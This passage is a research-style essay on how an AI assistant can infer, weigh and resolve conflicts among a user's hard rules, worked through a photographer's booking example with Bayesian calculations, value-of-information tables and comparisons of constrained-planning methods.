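In other studies, people's choices closely matched what they had said. Green and Srinivasan report that Srinivasan asked 54 MBA students which job features were totally unacceptable, several months before they chose a job. None took a job with a feature they had ruled out. In a study of coffee purchases, brands that people had called totally unacceptable made up less than 1% of the volume they bought. These results are good evidence that the labels predict behaviour but, like the photographer's refusals, they could reflect strong dislike instead of hard rules. Zero cases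 out of 54 is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. Srinivasan asked whether students would reject any job with the feature, however attractive it was otherwise. Green and Srinivasan recommend this kind of follow-up question, and suggest showing people the full range of options before asking what they would rule out. The photographer's assistant could ask, "Would you turn down a Saturday wedding at five times your usual fee?"

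People may also state their rules more accurately when they have a reason to be careful. In *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, Ding and colleagues (2011) asked people to write, in their own words, the rules an agent should follow in choosing a mobile phone or a car for them. Participants had a real chance of receiving the product. The written rules predicted which phones people would consider about as well as statistical methods that inferred the rules from people's judgements. For cars, the written rules predicted better than the alternatives. An assistant's user has a similar reason to be careful, since a careless instruction can lead to a bad booking.

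All these studies measure how often a method predicts correctly, so wrongly predicting a purchase counts the same as wrongly ruling one out. For the photographer, booking a forbidden wedding may be much worse than missing a permitted one. The finite loss that best predicts a person's choices could therefore be too small for an assistant to act on.

### The argument that behaviour should win

There is a simple argument for following behaviour when it conflicts with a stated rule:

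1. An assistant should make the choices that the person would make.
2. Past choices predict a person's later choices better than their instructions do.
3. So when the two conflict, the assistant should follow the past choices.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, provide evidence for the second step. They had 267 US adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose from 13 new pairs. Participants could win money from their own choices or the agent's. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones, compared with 71% from the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions did. Participants also chose which version of the agent would act for them, but they picked the better one no more often than chance.

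The gap of three percentage points is small, and it doesn't hold for everyone. Choices were the better guide for about half of the participants and instructions for about a quarter, with no difference for the rest. When an AI in the participants' position wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices. The difficulty was therefore in putting the preferences into words, which is harder for an attitude to risk than for a rule like "no Saturdays".

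Concrete statements also seem to predict behaviour better than general ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who rated the importance of seven qualities of an AI's answers, such as creativity and factual accuracy, and then rated answers from 21 models. These general priorities did not predict how much weight people gave to an answer's length. But people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation. By analogy, an assistant should learn more from "I never work Saturdays" than from "I value my free time".

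A more basic reply rejects the first step. People can sincerely hold a value and still act against it, as Baron and Leshner accept. Suppose the photographer has worked five Saturdays, regretted each one, and now tells the assistant not to accept any more Saturday bookings. An assistant that acted on a perfect prediction of the photographer's behaviour would sometimes accept another. But the photographer may have delegated the bookings to avoid giving in again.

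This reply works only if the person would endorse the rule on reflection, and people sometimes state values because they sound good. Green and Srinivasan cite a study in which MBA students ranked salary sixth among the factors that mattered in a job, while conjoint analysis of their preferences put it first. If the photographer regretted a lapse, that would be some evidence that they want help keeping the rule, but a request to be stopped next time would be much better evidence.

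### A statement as evidence

An assistant can use a statement in the same way as a refusal, by asking how likely the person would be to make it with and without the rule. Suppose that people with a hard rule say "I never work Saturdays" 80% of the time, and people without one say it 30% of the time, because "never" often means "hardly ever". After twenty refusals, the statement gives

P(rule | refusals and statement) = (0.78 × 0.8) / (0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.3) = 0.624 / 0.690 = 0.90

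If the photographer had the same opportunity to mention a rule and didn't, the probability would fall to 0.50.

The next table allows for slips, using the earlier assumption that a photographer with the rule accepts 2% of Saturday jobs by mistake.

| Behaviour | Probability of the rule without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| No offers yet | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 20 refusals | 0.70 | 0.86 |
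| 20 refusals, then 1 acceptance | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 15 refusals and 5 acceptances | Less than 0.01 | Less than 0.01 |

The statement matters most when the behaviour is ambiguous. It makes almost no difference for someone who has accepted five jobs out of twenty, because five slips would be very unlikely at a slip rate of 2%.

The calculation assumes that the refusals don't affect what a photographer without a rule would say. But a photographer without a rule who has refused twenty jobs in a row might say "I never work Saturdays" just to describe the past. If 70% of such people would say it, the statement would raise the probability only from 0.78 to 0.80.

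Even the rise to 0.90 has little effect on the choice from the menu. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the assistant takes the weekday job both before and after the statement. With a limit of 0.05 on the violation probability, it takes the Friday job both times. The shield that turns on at a posterior of 0.8 does change the choice, from the wedding to the weekday job.

### A statement as a command

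"Don't book me on Saturdays" is an instruction, and no record of past Saturdays can make it false. If the assistant treats "I never work Saturdays" as an instruction too, it must enforce the rule regardless of the evidence about the photographer's habits.

The two approaches differ most for the photographer who has accepted five jobs out of twenty. If the assistant treats the statement as evidence, the probability that the rule holds is about 0.1%. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the expected penalty for the wedding is only about one point, so the assistant accepts the wedding. If it treats the statement as a command, it declines.

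The argument for treating a stated rule as a command is that the photographer has the authority to decide how to spend Saturdays, even if their past behaviour has been inconsistent. A photographer who told a human booking agent to keep Saturdays free would be justifiably annoyed if the agent replied that their past behaviour suggested otherwise. But a command still needs interpretation. Past behaviour can help to show whether keeping Saturdays free rules out editing at home, and a remark in conversation may not have been an instruction.

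The assistant can assign a probability to the photographer's remark being an instruction. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the wedding is the best option only if that probability is below about 4%. At 10%, the assistant would decline the wedding, despite the five accepted jobs. When the penalty is large, it therefore matters less whether the assistant treats the remark as evidence or as a command, unless it is nearly certain that the remark was only a description.

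Designers should specify whether stated rules or past behaviour take priority, because models differ in which they follow. Ellis and Huang found that Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow written instructions when the instructions and past choices favoured different lotteries.

### Rules to state and habits to infer

An agent needs both a statement and a record of behaviour to follow some preferences. In *Harness Evolution as Learning*, Gan, Gong and Liu (2026) tested a personal agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 in simulated messaging and payment apps. Without information about the user's preferences, the agent never ended text messages with the user's first name or used the required format for payment notes. Stating these preferences reduced violations from 100% to 0% for the messages and to 7% for the notes.

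A third preference was to pay with the user's habitual card. With this preference stated, the violation rate was still 78%, because the statement didn't specify the card. The agent had to work it out from 20 past payments, each showing the card used and whether the user had accepted it. Giving the model the full record helped, but not reliably. Violations fell to 0% when a simple program counted how often the user had accepted each card and reported the one with the highest rate to the agent.

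Gan and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected a wrong card and let the agent try again, up to three attempts in all. This left violations at 39%. With only four or five cards to choose from, three different random guesses would miss the right one 25% to 40% of the time, so the agent may have done little more than eliminate cards.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so stronger models might read the record better. But counting is easy for ordinary software, so an assistant could use a language model to recognise which emails are Saturday offers, then calculate the probability of a rule with a few lines of code.

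The agent followed preferences much less reliably when it learned them from corrections than when they were stated clearly. In a separate test with five preferences, it violated 7% of the applicable preferences when it had explicit descriptions of them and 88% when it had no information. With each of four methods of learning from the user's complaints, it still violated about 48% or more after 24 tasks. Part of the gap arose because, for two of the preferences, the user complained about what was wrong without saying what they wanted.

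### Letting behaviour add rules but not remove them

A cautious designer might let the system add restrictions based on behaviour but lift them only when the person says so. The system could then infer a rule against Saturday work from twenty refusals, but it could not cancel a rule the photographer had stated because of five accepted Saturday jobs.

This protects people who want help keeping a rule. It also prevents a lapse, or a few bookings made under client pressure, from gradually becoming permission. If the photographer really has changed their mind, they can lift the rule with one message.

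The drawback is that mistaken restrictions accumulate. Suppose there are 40 plausible rules that the photographer doesn't have, and the assistant has a 5% chance each year of wrongly adopting each one. After five years it would be enforcing about nine of them, unless the photographer noticed some, which is unlikely because the blocked offers never reach the photographer, as with the mistaken shield.

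A growing list can also make an assistant worse at following the rules that matter. As Gan and colleagues gave their agent more notes about eight preferences, violations fell from about 77% with no notes to 20% with ten, then rose to between 25% and 27% with 20 to 150 notes, although every note was relevant. Many of the notes repeated the same preferences in different words, so the result might differ for a list of distinct rules.

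A better version would protect only stated rules. Later behaviour should be able to narrow or remove a restriction inferred from behaviour alone. When behaviour conflicts with a stated rule, the assistant should keep the rule and ask about the conflict. If the photographer personally accepts a Saturday job, the assistant should honour that booking without treating it as permission to accept other Saturday jobs.

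### What an answer is worth

Suppose now that the offers stay open long enough for the assistant to ask one question, and the photographer will truthfully say whether the rule exists. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the value of asking is:

1. Without an answer, the assistant takes the weekday job, which scores 40 − 0.78 = 39.2 points.
2. If the photographer confirms the rule, which has a probability of 0.78, the assistant still takes the weekday job, for 39 points.
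3. If the photographer denies it, which has a probability of 0.22, the assistant takes the wedding, for 100 points.
4. The expected score with an answer is 0.78 × 39 + 0.22 × 100 = 52.4, so the answer is worth about 13 points.

All of the gain comes from the possibility that there is no rule, because confirming the rule doesn't change the booking. This depends on the penalty.

| Penalty | Choice without asking | Choice if the rule is confirmed | Choice if the rule is denied | Value of the answer |
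|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A: Saturday wedding | A | A | 0 |
| 50 | A: Saturday wedding | B | A | 6 |
| 100 | B: Friday job | B | A | 9 |
| 1,000 | C: weekday job | C | A | 13 |
| 100,000 | D: no job | D | A | 22 |

When the penalty is 50, the answer is useful because it can prevent a breach, but at larger penalties it is useful because it can let the assistant stop following a rule that may not exist. A very cautious assistant therefore has the most to gain from asking.

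The answer is worth less when the assistant is already fairly sure. If the photographer's earlier statement had raised the probability of the rule to 0.90, a truthful answer would be worth only about 6 points at a penalty of 1,000. If the past offers had been poor and the probability were 0.34, the answer would be worth about 36 points.

A question can do more than 13 points of harm if it interrupts a shoot, or if it is the tenth that day. Waiting for a reply could also lose all the offers, and if the chance of that were more than about 25%, the assistant would do better to book the weekday job immediately. But the answer would also apply to later bookings, so a question that did 50 points of harm would still be worth asking if the same kind of menu came up four times.

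The paper *Vision* (2026), on assistants that act without waiting for a request, suggests letting users limit how many questions the assistant asks, postpone questions, or mark times when it should not interrupt. It also suggests letting users quickly correct what the assistant has inferred, with replies such as "only when I am alone". For the photographer, a reply like "only for strangers" would also settle the family exception.

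### When the answer is unreliable

The question is worth 13 points if the photographer answers truthfully. If the reply were only as informative as the earlier statement, 80% of people with the rule would claim to have it, and so would 30% of people without it. The probability of the rule would then be 0.90 if the photographer claimed to have it and 0.50 if not. The assistant would take the weekday job in both cases, so the question would be worth nothing.

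The assistant would switch to the Friday job only if someone without the rule were about five times as likely to deny it as someone with it. It would accept the wedding only if they were about 80 times as likely. A casual "Saturdays are fine, I suppose" is probably not that reliable, so the assistant should ask about the particular wedding before accepting it.

Sometimes the person doesn't yet know the answer to a question about their preferences. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and answer questions about ten of its features. Participants could answer each question directly, or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

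Saracay and colleagues then tested five leading models with simulated shoppers who could form some preferences only after the right kind of help. No model led the shopper to the right item more than 56% of the time in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start, but the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after a five-turn conversation. The models could search well enough, but they did too little to help shoppers work out what they wanted, and some relied heavily on questions.

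The photographer may likewise be unable to say whether any Saturday job would be acceptable, but can answer at once when shown this wedding, with its fee and hours. However, the example may influence the answer. Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as unlocked if the person wrote something down, which doesn't show that the person would say the same a week later. A series of specific offers can also produce quite different answers from an open question, as Bartels and Medin found with the endangered fish. If the photographer accepts this wedding after seeing the details, the assistant can safely book it, but it has learned much less about whether the photographer would accept the next one.

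## Inferred rules that cannot all be kept

Suppose the photographer has agreed to shoot a wedding on a Friday, and a storm forces the couple to move it to Saturday. The assistant has inferred three rules, and each possible reply breaks one of them. The numbers are the rules' posterior probabilities.

| Reply | Saturday rule: no paid work on Saturdays (0.78) | Booking rule: never withdraw from a confirmed booking (0.90) | Handover rule: never send another photographer (0.70) |
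|---|---|---|---|
| Work on Saturday | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Withdraw | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Send a colleague | Kept | Kept | Broken |

Rules are jointly unsatisfiable when no available option keeps them all. In this case the assistant can keep any two of the three rules but not all three, although on most days it could keep them all.

Rules that only prohibit actions don't conflict in this way as long as doing nothing is permissible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this point about the hard constraints in Claude's constitution. They restrict only Claude's own actions, so refusing always complies with all of them, although it can clash with Claude's other values. Anthropic accepts the awkward consequence that Claude should not undermine human oversight even to prevent someone else's bioweapons attack. The booking rule is different because it requires the photographer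 to do something, and an assistant that does nothing leaves the couple without a photographer.

### Four diagnoses

| Diagnosis | What is true in the example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Real dilemma | The photographer holds all three rules, and there is no other reply | Decide which rule to break |
| False rule | The photographer has never minded sending a colleague, but nobody suitable was free before | Drop the handover rule |
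| Rule inferred too broadly | The booking rule never covered bookings that the client moves | Narrow the booking rule and withdraw |
| Missing option | The couple would be just as happy with Sunday | Offer Sunday |

Only a real dilemma forces the assistant to break a rule that the photographer holds. The other three cases each have a harmless alternative, if the assistant can find it.

A person's wishes can create a real dilemma without being confused. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants a kitchen robot to keep the cupboards closed and to open and close them as little as possible. These wishes are usually compatible, but they conflict if every cupboard is open when the robot starts.

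### How small errors add up

If an assistant has inferred five independent rules and is 90% sure of each, the probability that all five are real is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

| Number of rules | All real, if each is 90% certain | All real, if each is 99% certain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

An extra rule can forbid options but never permit any, so an assistant with a long list of inferred rules will sometimes find every option forbidden when at least one breaks no real rule. In the storm example, the probability that all three rules are real is 0.78 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.49, so it is slightly more likely than not that at least one reply breaks no real rule. The assistant doesn't know which reply that is, but sending a colleague has the best chance, at 30%.

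These figures depend on the errors being independent. If the assistant overestimated how tempting all the past offers were, several of its rules might be false for the same reason.

### What a past conflict shows

Suppose the assistant learns that the photographer once fell ill on the morning of a wedding and had to either withdraw or send a colleague. The record doesn't show which. Before this discovery, the booking rule had a probability of 0.9 and the handover rule 0.7, so the probability that both were real was 0.63. If nobody ever breaks a hard rule, they can't both be real. That leaves a probability of 0.37 for the other possibilities, and

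P(booking rule | conflict) = (0.9 × 0.3) / 0.37 = 0.73

P(handover rule | conflict) = (0.7 × 0.1) / 0.37 = 0.19

The handover rule loses more because it was the more doubtful of the two.

The assumption that nobody ever breaks a hard rule is questionable here. The photographer did not choose to be ill, and the illness would have forced someone who holds both rules to break one. If people can break hard rules when forced to, the conflict alone is no evidence against either rule. The table compares the two assumptions and shows what the assistant should conclude if it learns what the photographer did, supposing that people who hold both rules, and people who hold neither, are as likely to withdraw as to send a colleague.

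| What the assistant knows | Hard rules are never broken: booking | Handover | People can be forced to break one: booking | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was a conflict | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The photographer withdrew | 0 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| The photographer sent a colleague | 0.95 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

The truth may lie between the two assumptions, because people with strict rules often try to avoid situations where they would have to break one. If someone with both rules would have avoided half of these conflicts, the probabilities after an unexplained conflict would be 0.85 and 0.56.

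Narcomey and colleagues call a constraint soft if the person would accept losing it either because of the cost or because it conflicts with something else. This definition is too broad for the assistant's purposes. A photographer might send a colleague rather than leave a couple without a photographer, but never in order to take a better-paid job. If the assistant treated the rule against handovers as soft, it might start sending colleagues whenever another job paid enough.

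If two rules have conflicted before, the person's choice also shows which one they put first, at least on that occasion. Without such a record, the assistant could try to predict the priority from the person's broader values. In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues use a model of this kind for people who have made conflicting commitments about sharing their data. It predicts which commitment a user would rather keep from values such as privacy and safety.

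A person's choices in several past conflicts may not fit any single order of priority. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, measure the problem by the smallest number of choices that must be treated as mistakes for one ranking to fit the rest. In their example, someone chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, then picks x when all three are available. The ranking x, y, z requires only one mistake. Without the last choice, any one of the first three could be the mistake.

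With a more flexible model, we can also avoid treating any choice as a mistake. For example, the person might discard z whenever y is available, and otherwise prefer z to x and x to y. But Akgün and Gerasimou find 12 versions of this two-stage model that fit the same four choices, so a perfect fit is weak evidence of what the person wants.

### How people resolve conflicts between protected values

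In their first experiment, Baron and Leshner asked students what they would do if two of their protected values conflicted. The most common answers were that human life must always prevail and that one should choose whatever does the least damage.

Experiment 5 examined this more systematically. Its 52 participants imagined being the US president and judged cuts to ten programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of laws against sweatshops. They then said which programme in each of 20 pairs they would cut if they had to. The table gives the results for the 32 participants with enough protected and unprotected values to compare.

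| Response | Both values protected | Neither value protected |
|---|---|---|
| One value should have priority | 53% | 57% |
| Some of both should be cut | 35% | 45% |
| Cutting either would be morally wrong | 7% | 0% |
| Choices like this can always be avoided | 23% | 12% |

In 66% of conflicts between two protected values, participants thought sacrificing either value would not be immoral. This supports the view that someone can break a protected value in a conflict without giving it up.

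The evidence is limited, though. The questions were about public spending, not the participants' own conduct, and the definition of a protected value was loose enough to include people who merely feared a slippery slope. Preferring to cut some of both is also odd if the values are absolute, since it sacrifices both. Similarly, a photographer who worked half of Saturday and sent a colleague for the other half would break two rules instead of one.

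Baron and Leshner suggest that people who thought such choices could always be avoided may have been thinking wishfully, or may have been right that these conflicts are rare. An assistant therefore has reason to look for an option it has missed before sacrificing anything. The photographer might be annoyed to learn that the assistant had sent a colleague without asking the couple about Sunday.

### What each architecture does

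| Architecture | What happens when no option keeps every rule | Result in the storm example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | It sacrifices the lowest rule | With bookings first and Saturdays second, it sends a colleague |
| CMDP | No policy fits the budgets | It has no solution |
| Shield | It blocks every action | The result depends on the fallback |
| Large penalty | It chooses the lowest total penalty | With 1,000 points per rule, it sends a colleague |

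The lexicographic assistant can always choose an action, but it ignores how likely the lower rules are. It would still send a colleague even if the handover rule were certain and the Saturday rule had a probability of only 1%.

In the CMDP, suppose each rule has its own budget of 0.05. Randomising can't satisfy all three budgets, because the assistant could work on Saturday at most 6.4% of the time, withdraw 5.6% of the time and send a colleague 7.1% of the time, which adds up to only 19% rather than the required 100%. If the assistant adjusts its multipliers during training, each breach raises the multiplier on the broken rule until another reply scores better. That reply then breaks a different rule and raises that rule's multiplier. The assistant keeps cycling through the replies while all three multipliers grow without limit.

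A designer could make the problem solvable by raising every budget to 0.27. The assistant would then choose each reply about a third of the time. No rule would exceed its budget, but the photographer would presumably not consider choosing replies at random a solution.

A shield needs a fallback action, but an action that is safe in one situation may be harmful in another. Declining work was the safest of the original options, but in the storm it means withdrawing, which breaks the rule most likely to be real.

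With penalties, several minor rules can together outweigh a major one. Suppose the penalty for breaking the booking rule is 1,000 points, and the photographer can keep a booking only by starting before dawn, driving for three hours and borrowing equipment. If each of these breaks a minor rule with a penalty of 400 points, the total is 1,200, so the assistant withdraws from the booking. This is a mistake if the photographer would accept any amount of inconvenience to keep a booking. If all four rules matter equally, however, the penalties should be equal, and it makes sense to break one rule instead of three.

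Uncertainty makes it more likely that many rules will together outweigh one. With a penalty of 1,000 points per rule, breaking ten rules that each have a probability of 0.1 carries an expected penalty of 1,000. Breaking the Saturday rule, which has a probability of 0.78, carries an expected penalty of 780. An assistant could therefore break the Saturday rule, which probably exists, to avoid breaking ten rules that are each unlikely to exist.

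It is also hard to predict which rule a trained neural network will break when it cannot keep them all. Alcaraz doubts that anyone can reliably determine whether an agent trained with penalties favours some norms over others when they conflict.

### Finding the rules that conflict

Before choosing a rule to break, the assistant needs to know which rules are responsible. A minimal conflict set is a set of rules that no option can satisfy together, but that becomes satisfiable if any one of them is removed. Suppose the assistant has two more rules for the photographer, one against driving for more than three hours and one against fees below €300. It can find a minimal conflict set by trying to do without each rule:

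1. Remove the fee rule. There is still no acceptable reply, so leave it out.
2. Remove the driving rule. There is still no acceptable reply, so leave it out.
3. Remove the handover rule. Sending a colleague is now acceptable, so put the rule back.
4. Remove the booking rule. Withdrawing is now acceptable, so put the rule back.
5. Remove the Saturday rule. Working is now acceptable, so put the rule back.

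The three remaining rules are the conflict. *QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) speeds up this kind of search by dividing the rules into groups. For example, if the first 20 of 40 rules already conflict, a single check is enough to set the other 20 aside. The method also considers which rules matter most to the user when explaining the conflict and suggesting which rules to keep. It works with many kinds of solver, and a commercial tool for configuring products uses it.

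A minimal conflict set shows where to look for a false rule, but there may be several such sets, so repairing one doesn't always remove the others. A conflict set also doesn't show the photographer what is still possible. A more useful message would be "I can keep any two of these three rules, or all of them if the couple can move to Sunday."

### Breaking as little as possible

If the conflict is real, the assistant has to decide which rules to break. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) assigns each rule a reward that a plan earns only by keeping the rule, and selects the plan with the highest total. If the rewards are 4 for the booking rule, 2 for the Saturday rule and 1 for the handover rule, working earns 5, withdrawing earns 3 and sending a colleague earns 6, so the assistant would send a colleague.

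To find the best plan, Tůmová and colleagues combine a model of the robot's possible movements with a record of progress on each rule, then search the combined model once. Trying every subset of the rules would be simpler, but five rules have 32 subsets and twenty have over a million.

Their method adds up the rewards, so minor rules can again outweigh a major one unless the rewards are far enough apart, such as 4, 2 and 1. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version that gives each rule a priority level and a weight. If the planner compares the levels in order and uses the weights only within a level, minor rules can be traded off against one another without ever outweighing a major one.

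Another weakness of all-or-nothing rewards is that once a plan has broken a rule, breaking it further adds no penalty. If the photographer has to work on Saturday, ten hours would count the same as two. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) describes a planner that chooses which safety rules to break and also minimises how unsafe the result is. In a test on a university campus, a self-driving golf cart left its lane to overtake a stalled vehicle and then returned, although cutting through the oncoming lane would have been the better route without the road rules. The assistant should likewise limit how far it breaks a rule, so working this Saturday would not be a reason to accept another job that evening.

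### Rules without a complete order

A priority list requires the assistant to rank every pair of rules, including pairs it knows nothing about. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by using a rulebook, a set of rules in which some pairs are ranked and others are not. Each rule assigns an outcome a number for how badly the outcome violates it, such as the time a car spends above the speed limit. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

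Censi and colleagues use "no concept of infeasibility", so even if every outcome is terrible, the car has to choose the least terrible one. In one example, a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and pass at a safe distance. The rule against being blocked ranks highest, so stopping is the worst choice. The rulebook doesn't rank lane-keeping against clearance, so it leaves the other two choices open. A developer can decide between them by ranking one of those two rules above the other.

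Suppose the assistant knows only that the photographer's booking rule ranks above the handover rule. Sending a colleague is then better than withdrawing, but neither can be compared with working on Saturday, because the Saturday rule is unranked. The assistant can therefore rule out withdrawing and ask one question: "Would you rather work this Saturday or send a colleague?"

Censi and colleagues also prove that adding a new rule below all the others never reverses an existing strict preference between outcomes. This is a useful safeguard for inferred rules, since a false rule at the bottom can only settle choices the other rules left open. But a real and important rule would also start at the bottom and stay there until the photographer promoted it.

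The original rulebooks judge outcomes after the fact. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them to plans with uncertain outcomes. Each rule has its own measure of risk ρ, such as the average or the worst case, and its own threshold γ. A plan's score on the rule is

max(ρ − γ, 0)

so all plans with a risk below the threshold tie. If the assistant uses violation probabilities with a threshold of 0.05, the Friday job on the original menu scores zero, as do the weekday job and no job. This removes conflicts that exist only because every option carries some minute risk. The storm remains a conflict, since the three replies still score between 0.65 and 0.85 on the rules they might break.

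Wongpiromsarn proves that if an alternative does better than the optimal plan on one rule, it must do worse on another rule that is not lower in priority. The assistant can therefore always explain its choice by naming that other rule. For example, if the rulebook ranked the Saturday rule above the handover rule and the assistant sent a colleague, it could say that working would have kept the handover rule but broken the Saturday rule.

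### When waiting also breaks a rule

Asking is usually the best response to a suspected conflict, but the couple may need an answer within the hour. If the assistant waits too long, the couple will find another photographer, which has the same effect as withdrawing.

Suppose breaking any real rule carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and the fee is ignored. Sending a colleague immediately has an expected penalty of 700 points. If the assistant waits and the photographer replies in time to say which rules are real, the assistant has to break a real rule only if all three are real, so the expected penalty is 491 points. If nobody replies and the booking lapses, the expected penalty is 900 points. Waiting indefinitely is therefore better than sending a colleague immediately only if the chance of no reply is below about 51%.

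But the assistant can ask now and send the colleague just before the deadline if there is still no answer. The expected penalty is then at most 700, however unlikely a reply is. This works only if the colleague is still free at the deadline, so the assistant should first ask the colleague to hold the date, without committing the photographer. If holding the date would break a rule or cost a large deposit, the advantage of waiting is smaller.

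Asking before making the commitment is better still. Anthropic gives the example of a surgeon who has doubts about an operation and should decline it rather than stop halfway, because an unfinished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. When the couple first asked about an outdoor wedding on a Friday, the assistant could have checked what would happen in bad weather and noticed that no reply would keep all three rules. It could then have asked the photographer what to do about a storm, or asked the couple to agree to Sunday as the backup date.
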